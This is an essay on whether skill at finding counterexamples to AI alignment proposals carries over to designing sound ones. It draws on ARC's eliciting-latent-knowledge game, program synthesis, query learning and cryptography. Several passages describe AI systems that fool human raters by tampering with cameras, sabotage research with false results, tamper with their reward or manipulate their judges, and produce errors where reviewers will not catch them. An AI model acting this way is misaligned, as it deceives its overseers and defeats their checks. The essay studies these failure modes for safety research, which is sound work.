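# Does skill at breaking alignment proposals carry over to building them?

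## What breaking and building an alignment proposal involve

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. An alignment proposal describes a method for getting that behaviour and the assumptions under which the method should work. The simplest proposal is roughly to have people rate what the system does and train the system to earn high ratings, on the assumption that the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a longer and more detailed proposal for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by producing false results. It proposes training the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The case for safety rests on four claims, including that an agent that does well at debate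 is mostly honest and that it will not become much less honest after deployment.

A reader of an alignment proposal can try to break it or build something better. Breaking means looking for a counterexample, which is a specific case within the proposal's assumptions where the method gives a bad result. Building means designing or repairing a proposal so that it has no counterexample. A proposal that has none is sound, whether or not anyone has looked for one. The breaker and the builder can each be a person or an AI system, and some people and some systems are noticeably good at breaking. Whether that makes them good at building depends on what the two jobs involve, which is easier to see on a real problem.

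### One round of the game

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) approaches a single alignment problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. The same few researchers play both sides.

Their problem concerns the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The AI that operates the machinery is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the system carried out those actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage rates well. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters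 can judge only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds a false picture to the camera, will therefore rate as well as a plan that stops a thief. The task is to extract the predictor's information about the tampering, which it must somehow represent because otherwise it could not predict what a tampered camera would show.

The builder's first proposal adds a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would label many of the hard cases wrongly, so the builder trains the reporter only on easy ones, such as scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when the scenes become too complicated for people. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already represents what is happening, and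 the most natural way to answer a question may be to use that representation.

Now the breaker has to supply a test case, a particular way the world could be. In the test case Christiano and colleagues chose, the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it, so that fixing some values lets one compute probabilities for the rest. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

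The builder then describes the reporter that training ought to produce in this world, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It converts the values in the predictor's net into values in the human net and answers from those. The breaker replies with a bad reporter that training might produce instead, the human simulator. It uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

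The reply is so damaging because the human simulator fits the training data at least as well as the direct translator does. Let *t(x)* be the direct translator's answer about a scene *x*, and *h(x)* the answer a person watching the footage would give. Training compares the reporter's answers with people's labels, which are *h(x)*. The builder chose training scenes that people would get right, so *t(x) = h(x)* on all of them. Both reporters therefore fit the data perfectly and have the same loss, the number that training tries to make small. They differ only where *t(x) ≠ h(x)*, in the scenes with tampering that no person can see, and those scenes are the reason for wanting a reporter. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator copies it and achieves the lower loss.

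Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would find the human simulator or the direct translator. Under their rules, that uncertainty is enough to break the proposal.

The builder can either contest the scenario or concede and propose a new method. To contest it, the builder can demand more detail and look for an inconsistency, or argue that the method would learn the right reporter after all. Here the builder concedes and proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then supply the labels. The operator knows things the watchers missed, so a reporter that imitates a watcher now gets some training scenes wrong.

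The breaker responds by upgrading the human simulator. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. A reporter that checks for all hundred, using only human concepts, will catch whatever the operator tried. It will still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands. The builder next brings in AI assistants to widen human understanding. The breaker objects that training assistants able to teach people everything the vault's AI has learned might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI itself, and a solution that needs that much computing power does not count.

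Later the builder stops changing the data and tries to penalise the bad reporter, the human simulator, for being complicated. Training now minimises the loss plus a complexity penalty *C*, and since both reporters have the same loss, it favours the one with the smaller *C*. This can fail when the predictor is large. The human simulator must contain the whole human net, but the size of that net is fixed, so the simulator's *C* is fixed too. The direct translator needs only a dictionary between the two nets, but its *C* may grow with the size of the predictor's net and eventually exceed the simulator's. Penalising computing time works better. The breaker still has an answer, but Christiano and colleagues consider it weaker than the earlier ones and leave the approach open for further work.

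In each of these rounds the builder needed a new mechanism, while the breaker mostly modified the same bad reporter. That reflects well on the counterexample, but it also means that someone could defeat a long list of proposals with one very good idea.

### The worst-case rule

Christiano and colleagues grant that nobody thinks a large neural network, or a person, really reasons by inference in one tidy Bayes net. They still count failure in this scenario against a proposal, because the scenario is logically consistent and physically possible, and a method that is supposed to work in every case must work in this one, however unlikely it is.

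To win, the breaker must argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has enough information to answer correctly. Borderline cases do not count. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

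A story can also fail when someone fills in the details. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), an earlier essay on the same way of working, gives an example. Christiano had a story against imitative generalization, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. In the story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and reads its camera data off the simulation. This turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. He then found a messier version, in which the model was merely lower-level or stranger than the human one, and judged that the difficulty remained. Both steps were part of breaking the proposal, and the second took a good deal of construction.

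Christiano thinks this severe standard may make the research easier. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can work through ideas faster. They can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm should handle those too. And a method that survives a wide range of imagined failures has a better chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. He worries that a method that relies on people being able to outwit the AI might stop working soon after AI reaches human level, leaving no time to develop another. He presents his approach as a bet, and put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent.

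*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) defends the game, but a commenter under the essay objects that it drives people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are "exploring a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter's example is an agent that is rewarded for approaching diamonds and might come to pursue either diamonds or the reward process. The commenter says that a breaker points to the bad outcome and everyone drops the method, when experiments could have shown which training settings lead to which outcome. Demski replies that the builder can make exactly that argument, and that players who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly.

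His answer works for a probabilistic version of the game that he also describes, in which the builder claims only that failure is improbable and states the assumptions that make it so. It works less well for ARC's worst-case version, where a proposal counts as flawed if it can fail at all, however improbably. A breaker with a perfect record under that rule has not shown any ability to tell likely failures from remote ones, which someone deciding which design to pursue will need.

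### What each job demands

Demski says that builders and breakers guard against different kinds of error. The builder argues that a proposal is safe, using few assumptions, stating each one openly, making it as plausible as possible, and reasoning soundly from them to a worthwhile guarantee. The breaker looks for a plausible case that casts doubt on an assumption, or for a gap in the argument, meaning a case that satisfies every assumption and still ends badly. The human simulator exposes a gap, because the method can fail even when every label in the training set is correct. Demski adds that a good counterexample should challenge the central idea of a proposal and rule out as many similar proposals as possible.

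A smaller example shows that breaking a proposal can take much less work than repairing it. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) has a person alternate between the two roles. Its sample proposal is to build an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own, so that it has no reason to act against anyone. The sample objection, a few lines long, is that six months later a competitor builds an AI that does act in the world, and the oracle has done nothing to prevent the resulting disaster. The repair is to have the oracle forecast which research programmes will end in catastrophe and advise on how to persuade the people running them to stop. The builder must then defend several new claims about how well the oracle forecasts, whether its advice persuades anyone, and whether the warning comes in time.

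| Skill | In breaking | In building |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the assumption that carries the weight | Needed: in the ARC round, that right answers on easy scenes pick out the honest reporter | Needed, for one's own design |
| Constructing a case | Needed: two different Bayes nets and a human simulator | Needed, to test the design before others do |
| Arguing that the case is possible | Needed | Needed, along with the ability to argue that a breaker's case is not possible |
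| Inventing a method | Not needed | Needed: for example, letting the operator supply the labels |
| Trading safety against cost | Needed only to object that a method costs too much | Needed throughout |
| Judging when to stop | Easy after a success, since one valid counterexample is enough | Hard, since no number of failed attacks proves a design sound |

The table includes cost because a proposal can fail by being uncompetitive. Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is badly misaligned or uncompetitive. He reasons that developers will pass over a safe method that performs much worse than the unsafe alternative. He and his colleagues therefore look for a solution that needs only slightly more computation than the unprotected system. A breaker has to show only one of these failures, while a builder has to avoid both, and many changes that help with one make the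 other worse.

Knowing when to stop repairing a proposal is probably the hardest skill to teach. In the comments under *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asks how Christiano decides that a failure story is bad enough to send him back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah's example is iterated amplification, a scheme in which a person working with AI assistants trains the next, stronger assistant. Critics had raised hard cases early on, such as translating between two languages when the people involved know only one of them. Christiano replies that he sets a low bar: "a story is basically plausible until proven implausible". He adds that iterated amplification was probably never free of failure stories, but that until the middle of 2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. So he had counterexamples for years, but whether to mend the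 scheme or drop it was a builder's judgement that he made on other grounds.

### Two scores and three meanings of transfer

Comparing the two skills requires a measure of each. A breaker score is the share of flawed proposals in a test set for which a breaker gives a valid counterexample. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound proposals that the breaker wrongly declares flawed, is also needed because a breaker who calls every proposal flawed could otherwise look skilled. A builder score is the share of a builder's proposals that hold up under independent attack or other independent checks. A proposal can hold up and still be flawed, because the attackers may have missed something.

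"Transfer" from breaking to building can then mean three different things, and people slide between them easily.

"Carry over" can mean that people or systems that score higher at breaking proposals also tend to score higher at building them. Showing this correlation would require measuring both scores in the same group.

Carryover can mean a training effect, where practice in one skill improves the other. Researchers could show this by giving some of a group of comparable builders practice at breaking and finding that their builder scores rose more than the others' did.

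Carrying over can also mean that high skill at breaking proposals is enough for high skill at building them. Evidence for this would be people or systems chosen only for their scores at breaking proposals, whose own proposals then held up under independent attack.

General intelligence could raise scores at both breaking and building, producing a strong correlation even if practice at breaking taught nothing about building. Practice at breaking could also make every builder somewhat better but still leave most of them unable to produce a sound design.

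Alignment researchers already act on the training effect. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), by someone who spent about a decade on the problem, tells newcomers to play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would: break five proposals, do other things for a while, then perhaps come up with one or two and break those as well. The author admits to giving no evidence or justification for this advice, though it may well be right. The advice is mostly to practice breaking, with a little building at the end, so a newcomer who followed it and improved would not learn which part had helped.

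### Why breaker scores are the easier ones to get

Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time. This is the main reason for wanting AI systems to do alignment research. It also makes deference tempting, meaning acting on an AI's judgement or proposal without independently checking its content.

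Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that much of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Rewarding an AI for work that people approve of will then produce work that looks right to them, with the remaining errors mostly where reviewers are least likely to catch them. One alternative is to train the AI on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Breaking proposals is an obvious candidate for the easier task. But nobody could confirm directly that the skill had carried over, because people cannot grade the harder tasks.

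Breaking a proposal is easier to grade than building one because a reader can often check a counterexample. Someone who has never worked on alignment can follow the human simulator argument, see that the two reporters agree on all the training scenes, and see where they differ. Christiano concedes that a story about the world, unlike a counterexample in computer science, can never be fully precise. But the reader still has one specific case to examine, while checking that a proposal is sound means thinking about all the cases nobody has mentioned.

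People who design tests for AI systems have run into the same difference. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure reasoning on questions with no verifiable answer, including ones about risks from advanced AI. They collected 560 texts that each defend a position, along with 1,461 arguments against those positions, and had experts rate the arguments. They focused on arguments partly to avoid having to establish which positions are true. This collection supplies 60 percent of a model's score on their index, and the rest comes from tests of logical consistency and of reasoning about decisions. So far, the 60 percent covers only how well a model judges objections, which is related to the breaker score but different from it. They can also ask one model to write a new objection and have another rate it against the examples, and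 they report that these ratings are fairly accurate.

Judging whole proposals is much less reliable. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals, colleagues who had rated the same pair agreed 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. The researchers were rating the quality of experimental plans, which is a vaguer matter than whether an alignment method has a counterexample. Even so, a builder score based on this kind of expert opinion would be very noisy.

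Scores for building do exist where a machine can check the work. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that devise methods against ten specific alignment failures, including deception. Automatic benchmarks measured how much of each failure a method removed, and the agents' best method against deception scored higher than ideas from experienced researchers. This kind of scoring only works for failures that a benchmark can detect. The SmartVault has no such benchmark, because no human observer can see the failure in question.

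## The logical difference between the two tasks, and the loop that connects them

Logic has a short way of writing down the difference between finding one counterexample and ruling them all out. Let *d* be a design, meaning a proposal of any kind, and let *a* be an attack, meaning a case that a breaker might bring against it. *F(d, a)* means that design *d* fails under attack *a*. To break a given design, someone has to show that

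∃*a* *F(d, a)*

which reads "there is an *a* such that *d* fails under *a*". To build, someone has to find a design that makes this true:

∃*d* ∀*a* ¬*F(d, a)*

which reads "there is a *d* such that, for all *a*, *d* does not fail under *a*".

Program synthesis, in which computers write programs to match a specification, has a problem with the same logical structure. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, states it as finding a program whose output is right for every input. She adds that proving a "there is" statement means producing a witness, a concrete object that makes the rest of the formula true. A breaker's witness is an attack, which is enough to show that a proposal fails, whereas a builder who offers a design as a witness must still show that it withstands every possible attack.

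A design is either sound or flawed, so a breaker who was certain to find any existing counterexample could also certify a design as sound by searching and finding none. The builder would still have to come up with a design worth certifying.

Real breakers have no such certainty, so their failed attacks do not amount to a proof. A hundred failed attacks establish ¬*F(d, a)* for a hundred values of *a*, which is a proof only if there are no other values. A computer can check all 256 possible inputs to a program that adds two 4-bit numbers, but an alignment proposal has to hold up in situations that nobody has listed.

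*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many errors can survive testing. The study used 403 incorrect programs submitted to programming competitions. A language model read each problem, but not the program, and wrote code to generate random test inputs. The tests ran for up to a minute per program and exposed 58 of the programs (14 percent), while the other 345 passed. Sinha and colleagues had favoured submissions whose errors were hard to find, including some that passed all the official tests before a human expert broke them, so the same tests would probably catch more errors in ordinary code.

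### When breaking is the harder job

The two formulas count cases but leave out the work of finding them, so they don't imply that breaking is easier in general. Of the 345 programs that survived random testing, 21 contained a deliberately planted line that made the program give a wrong answer only when one particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the programmers meant these lines as bait, since contestants earn extra points for breaking each other's programs. Such a line takes a moment to write, but if the number is 32 bits long, a random guess has about a one in four billion chance of hitting it.

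A person reading the code would spot the planted line quickly, because it looks odd. How hard a flaw is to find therefore depends on whether the breaker can look inside the design or can only try inputs. People cannot yet read a large neural network the way they read a short program.

Building a proposal can also be easy if it doesn't have to be competitive. Christiano and colleagues mention that a simple way to avoid the SmartVault problem is not to build AI systems that choose plans people cannot follow. This requires no clever training method, but it would be uncompetitive if those systems turned out to be very effective.

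The builder's formula can include this as a budget *c*:

∃*d* (*cost(d)* ≤ *c* and ∀*a* ¬*F(d, a)*)

With a large budget, a cautious design may satisfy the formula almost at once. With a small one, perhaps nothing does.

### Turning a breaker into a builder

Because both formulas are about the same relation *F*, a procedure that is good at finding attacks can help to find designs. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes Sketch, a system that does this for short, difficult programs. The programmer writes a program with holes in it and a test that the finished program must pass, and Sketch fills in the holes. In the simplest example, the program computes *y* = *x* × ??, where ?? is a hole, and it passes the test if *y* = *x* + *x* for every *x*.

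Solar-Lezama writes the general problem as ∃*φ* ∀*σ* *Q(φ, σ)*, where *φ* is a way of filling the holes, *σ* is an input, and *Q* says that the program works. He also describes it as a game in which a "demonic" player picks inputs to make the program fail and an "angelic" player picks values for the holes to keep it working. Checking every filling against every input is hopeless, since some partial programs have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible fillings. Sketch instead uses a repair loop that Solar-Lezama calls counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. With designs for fillings and attacks for inputs, it works like this:

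1. Start with every possible design as a candidate, and pick one attack at random.
2. Drop every candidate that fails under the newest attack.
3. If no candidates remain, stop and report that no design works.
4. Otherwise, pick any remaining candidate.
5. Have the breaker look for an attack that defeats it. If the breaker finds one, go back to step 2 with that attack. If not, stop and return the candidate.

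Suppose that the random first input to the doubling program is *x* = 0. Every number passes, because zero times anything is zero, so the loop might pick 7 for the hole. The breaker then finds *x* = 1, where the program gives 7 but should give 2. The breaker was only testing 7, but this input rules out every other wrong number too, so step 2 now drops every number except 2. The breaker finds no input where 2 fails.

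Step 4 builds the new candidate. This is much easier than the original problem because the candidate has to survive only the short list of attacks found so far. In Sketch, a SAT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions) does both this step and the search for counterexamples in step 5. Solar-Lezama remarks that techniques that had already proved successful at finding bugs also work for writing programs.

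This is relevant to transfer only because it shows that a machine for finding flaws and a list of possible designs are sometimes enough to produce a sound design.

The loop can succeed after trying very few of the possible designs. For AES, a standard encryption method, Sketch found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after about 600 candidates. Over some thirty test problems, the number of rounds rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct designs. On Solar-Lezama's fitted line, each additional round corresponds to about 40,000 times as many designs. The points scatter a good deal around that line, and he chose problems that Sketch could solve within fifteen minutes, so harder ones may behave differently.

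### Six designs and five attacks

Suppose there are six possible designs and five possible attacks.

| Design | Attacks that defeat it |
|---|---|
| D1 | A1 |
| D2 | A2 |
| D3 | A1 and A3 |
| D4 | A5 |
| D5 | None |
| D6 | A4 |

For brevity, this example skips the random first attack, and the loop takes the designs in order. It tries D1, and the breaker responds with A1. A1 also defeats D3, so the loop drops both designs. It then tries D2, which A2 defeats, and D4, which A5 defeats. When it tries D5, the breaker finds no attack, so the loop stops with a sound design, without having tested D3 or D6 or used A3 or A4.

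If the breaker no longer knows A5, it can still defeat D1, D2, D3 and D6, four of the five flawed designs, so its breaker score is 80 percent. It raises no false alarms. The loop goes through D1 and D2 as before and reaches D4, where the breaker finds nothing. The loop then stops and reports success, even though D4 is flawed.

The loop discards every design that the breaker can fault, leaving only D5, which is sound, and D4, whose flaw the breaker cannot see. If the loop picked designs in random order, it would return the flawed one half the time, even with an 80 percent breaker. The odds that a real proposal is sound after surviving attack depend on how common sound proposals were to begin with.

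If we next give the breaker A5 back and remove D5 from the designs, the breaker catches every flaw and scores 100 percent. The loop tries D1, D2, D4 and D6, eliminates D3 along the way, and correctly ends with nothing, because the list contains no sound design. Even a perfect breaker can leave us without a working design, which is the plainest reason to doubt that skill at breaking is enough for building.

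False alarms can produce the same empty result even when D5 is on the list. If the breaker wrongly claims that A2 defeats D5, the loop drops D5 along with D2 and then breaks everything else.

So the loop turns a good breaker into a good builder only if the generator (whatever supplies the candidates) can produce a sound design and the breaker can find every kind of flaw. Those two conditions are enough when there are six designs, because the loop can go through them one at a time. With 2³⁰⁰ designs, each repair must also remove a whole class of flaws, not just one instance.

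### A sound design within reach

In Sketch, the person writing the partial program decides which designs the generator can reach. One of Solar-Lezama's examples is finding the rightmost 0 in a string of bits with only three instructions. The programmer half remembers a trick that involves adding a constant, negating, and combining the results, so she writes an expression of that form with two holes. Sketch fills them with 0 and 1 in less than a second, but the idea that a trick of this kind would work came from the programmer.

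A programmer who remembers less can ask Sketch to consider every expression up to a certain size and let it search for longer. This can replace some of the insight with computing power, as long as the larger list contains a solution and the search remains practical.

If the list is infinite, the loop may never finish. Solar-Lezama gives the example of searching for a whole number whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No such number exists, but for any finite set of tests there is a number that passes them all, so the loop would keep producing a new number after each counterexample. Someone watching would see each new design survive every attack so far, and could easily mistake this for progress.

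Alignment researchers have no complete list of designs either. When ARC invited outsiders to work on the SmartVault problem in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it said it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of so far. Every design also failed in the run without D5, but that list was complete, so the empty result proved that no sound design existed. ARC had only run out of its own ideas, and offering prizes for new strategies was a sensible way to extend the list. A builder can also add designs while the loop is running, as mathematicians do in Imre Lakatos's account when they repair a conjecture after a counterexample.

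### A breaker without blind spots

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two requests that a loop can make of its breaker. In a counterexample query, the breaker returns a counterexample if it can find one, while a correctness query requires a breaker that always finds one if any exists. The difference matters only when the breaker returns nothing, because then only a correctness query shows that the design is right.

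ARC's game uses counterexample queries. Christiano and colleagues say their goal is a training strategy for which "we can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard". They deliberately set some counterexamples aside, such as a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation, which steers training away from needlessly complicated models, to prevent this. They are probably right, but if they were wrong, a breaker who set aside the same counterexamples would not notice.

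Sketch can miss errors too. For most of the problems involving whole numbers, its checker tried only inputs from 0 to 8. The finished programs also worked for larger numbers, but Solar-Lezama could establish this only by examining them by hand. For problems about bit strings of fixed length, the checker could cover every input, so finding no counterexample was a proof. In both cases the user knew exactly which inputs the checker had covered. When a person or a language model thinks hard about an alignment proposal and finds nothing wrong, nobody knows exactly what they covered.

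Some blind spots in the breaker prevent the loop from ever reaching a sound design. Jha and Seshia consider a breaker that looks only at cases smaller than one already known to work. Engineers do something similar when they simulate a system for only as long as its longest known good run. If the learner can remember everything it has seen, a loop with this breaker can learn fewer programs than a loop whose breaker may return any counterexample. Requiring the breaker to return the smallest counterexample doesn't change which programs the loop can learn. The comparison is less clear-cut when the learner's memory is limited, because the first breaker then lets it learn some programs that it can't learn with the other two.

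Random testing is a common substitute when nobody can answer a correctness query. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, works out what it can guarantee. If a design fails in at least a fraction *ε* of cases, its chance of passing *q* independent random tests is at most (1 − *ε*)^*q*. With *ε* = 0.01 and *q* = 300, this is about 5 percent. Three hundred passes are therefore decent evidence that the design fails in fewer than one case in a hundred, provided later cases come from the same source as the tests.

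The SmartVault does not meet that condition, because its AI's search can easily find the rare plans that fool the camera, even if a random sample would almost never include one.

### Repairs that remove a class of flaws

A perfect breaker can still be nearly useless if each of its counterexamples eliminates only one design. Angluin studied this in a setting close to the repair loop. A learner tries to identify an unknown set by proposing sets (equivalence queries), and a teacher either confirms each proposal or returns an item that it gets wrong. The teacher never misses an error, and the right answer is always among the candidates.

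Suppose the unknown set contains a single 20-bit string, and the learner may propose only sets of that kind. The teacher can always reply that the proposed string does not belong. Each reply eliminates only one candidate, so the learner may need 1,048,575 proposals.

Angluin shows that the learner can do far better if it may propose any set. It then proposes the set of items that belong to more than half of the remaining candidates. Any counterexample rules out at least half of them, so the learner needs at most 20 proposals to narrow 2²⁰ candidates to one. When each candidate contains a single string, the learner needs only one proposal. No string belongs to more than half of the candidates, so the learner proposes the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the hidden string.

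The teacher is equally good in both versions. The number of rounds falls from one million to one because the learner makes a better proposal, and making better proposals is a builder's skill. Angluin notes that the majority method is impractical in most fields because it requires keeping a list of every remaining candidate.

*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that the difficulty extends to more useful problems, such as identifying a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. No method that relies on equivalence queries alone can always do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, because a teacher can keep choosing counterexamples that each eliminate only a tiny fraction of the candidates. But in 1987 Angluin had already found a polynomial-time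 method for a learner that can also choose strings and ask whether the machine accepts them. At least in this small formal setting, the builder gains a great deal from running experiments instead of just waiting for objections.

Angluin's teacher is as unhelpful as the rules allow, and a colleague would choose better counterexamples. But even a helpful breaker can shorten the loop only so much. Jha and Seshia show that when the list of designs is finite, the loop needs at least as many counterexamples as the list's "teaching dimension", the smallest number of examples with which a teacher could single out any design on the list.

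The number of rounds the loop needs in Sketch depends heavily on the problem. According to the project overview *Program Synthesis*, an ordinary input eliminates about 90 percent of wrong candidates. At that rate, six inputs would reduce a million wrong candidates to about one. But when Solar-Lezama had Sketch build an addition program as an initially blank table of answers, each counterexample fixed one entry and gave no information about the others, so the loop needed as many rounds as there were possible inputs. Programs whose steps run in parallel cause a similar difficulty, because the counterexample is a schedule, or an order in which the steps happen, and it applies only to candidates that contain those steps.

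Objections to alignment proposals also vary in how widely they apply. The human simulator is a problem for any method that trains a reporter on human labels, whereas an objection to one detail of a proposal may not apply to the next. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski still counts it as progress, though slow, when a breaker senses that a whole approach is doomed but can only find technical flaws in one version after another.

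Demski also describes a fix that solved less of a problem than it seemed to. An AI that learns from rewards might tamper with the source of its reward. If it gets feedback only on its current situation, it can never learn that tampering is bad, because the reward is high after it tampers. Everitt and colleagues proposed giving feedback on other situations as well, so that a person could look at a hypothetical case of tampering and mark it as bad. Demski thinks this helps considerably, but he points out that the AI might then try to manipulate the people who do the judging in those other situations.

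## Cryptography: do people who break ciphers design better ones?

Cryptographers have run something like the repair loop in public for decades. Some publish ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it, and others publish attacks on those ciphers. Many do both at different times, so the field's history is a good place to look for a link between the two skills.

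A break is often only theoretical. An attacker can always try every possible key, which for a 128-bit key takes up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) counts any attack that takes less work as a break, even one that needs 2¹¹⁰ encryptions and that nobody could carry out. Such an attack is a counterexample to the designer's claim that no attack takes less work than trying every key.

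### What the folklore claims

Anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break". The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, although Schneier traces the idea back much further in *Schneier's Law*. Charles Babbage complained in 1864 that everyone who knows a little about deciphering feels sure he can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. David Kahn made much the same complaint in his history *The Codebreakers*.

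Schneier points out that people design a cipher, fail to break it, and take their failure as evidence that nobody can. But whatever stopped a designer from noticing a flaw while designing the cipher will probably stop him again when he attacks it.

An expert's failed attack is better evidence that a cipher is secure than a beginner's, so cryptographers also take a design more seriously when its designer has broken other systems. Schneier wrote in 2006 that when someone says his system is secure, the right reply is "Show me what you've broken". According to a reader's comment under his post, Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, said he would never trust an algorithm whose designer had not first spent a long time cracking codes. Snow was talking to Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP and admitted that he did not meet that standard. As a student,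 Zimmermann had invented a scheme that he thought no government could crack, and years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

Snow and Schneier treat a record of breaking ciphers as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a designer. Neither claims that a good codebreaker will design good ciphers. Choosing designers this way requires only that the two skills be correlated, not that practice at breaking ciphers improves design.

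Schneier's course makes a narrower claim about training. He writes that the only way to learn codebreaking is to break algorithm after algorithm, and he lists many in rough order of difficulty. He tells students to spend at least a week on each before looking at the published attack. By the end, he says, they will be able to break new algorithms and publish the results, but he makes no such promise about designing algorithms.

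### A designer who hired his breakers

In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client who badly wanted his own encryption algorithm but had never analysed anyone else's. The client said he was a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's company, Counterpane, analysed the algorithm and broke it in a day. The client repaired it twice, and Counterpane broke the second version in two days and then broke the third. The client was happy when the fourth version survived the 40 hours specified in the contract.

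Schneier thinks the client was in one way worse off than when he started. Any competent cryptographer could have seen that the first version was bad. The fourth came with a written report that experts had failed to break it in 40 hours. Another reviewer with a few days would probably have failed too, even though the cipher might have been easy to break in a month.

This was a repair loop with skilled breakers, an untrained builder and a small budget. Schneier credits such loops with making most good cryptographic systems good. His example is IPsec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic, which a committee designed in the open while many people attacked one version after another. IPsec received far more scrutiny than the client's algorithm, and its designers presumably knew more than the client did. We can't tell from one anecdote which difference mattered more. Schneier doesn't say what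 happened to the fourth version, so the client's builder score is unknown.

### What happened to 69 designs

A much larger test began in 2017, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published 69 proposals for encryption and digital signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. (A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message.) Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, searched the literature to count how many had been broken.

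Bernstein calls a scheme broken if someone has publicly shown an attack on its smallest proposed version that takes less computation than finding the key of AES-128, a standard cipher. NIST estimated that finding the key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations, or gates. The attack must defeat the kind of security the designers promised and apply to the original 2017 design. If it is uncertain how much computation an attack takes, he counts the scheme as unbroken.

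| Designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those that survived the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Those that NIST took into the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Cryptographers broke twenty-one schemes during the first round, which ended in January 2019. One attack on Edon-K recovered the secret in less than a minute, and attackers could break SRTPI in less time than its legitimate users needed to use it. Other schemes lasted for years. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round in 2022, a few weeks before cryptographers published an attack that broke one version in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

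Bernstein warns repeatedly that the true failure rates could be much higher, because schemes that are still unbroken may be broken later. At most 52 percent of the submissions were sound by his standard. He had earlier estimated, from the 15 entries in the contest that produced AES, that about a third of new ciphers are broken within a year. He doesn't record which designers had broken other people's schemes, so his figures give a rough upper limit on how often the field as a whole designs sound schemes, but they don't show whether its better breakers were better designers.

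They do show that a year of expert attack, followed by NIST's judgement, left many flaws undetected. If each of the 28 schemes NIST chose had had only a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least ten failures would have been about 1 in 4,000.

NIST's choices even did worse than the schemes it passed over, only 2 of which had been broken out of 20. Bernstein calculates that random selection would have produced a result this lopsided less than 1 percent of the time. But this treats each failure as independent. One paper broke four of NIST's ten failed choices, and another broke two more, so the ten failures represent only six lines of attack. Bernstein also suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure, or that its choices attracted more attackers. His data can't show which explanation is right.

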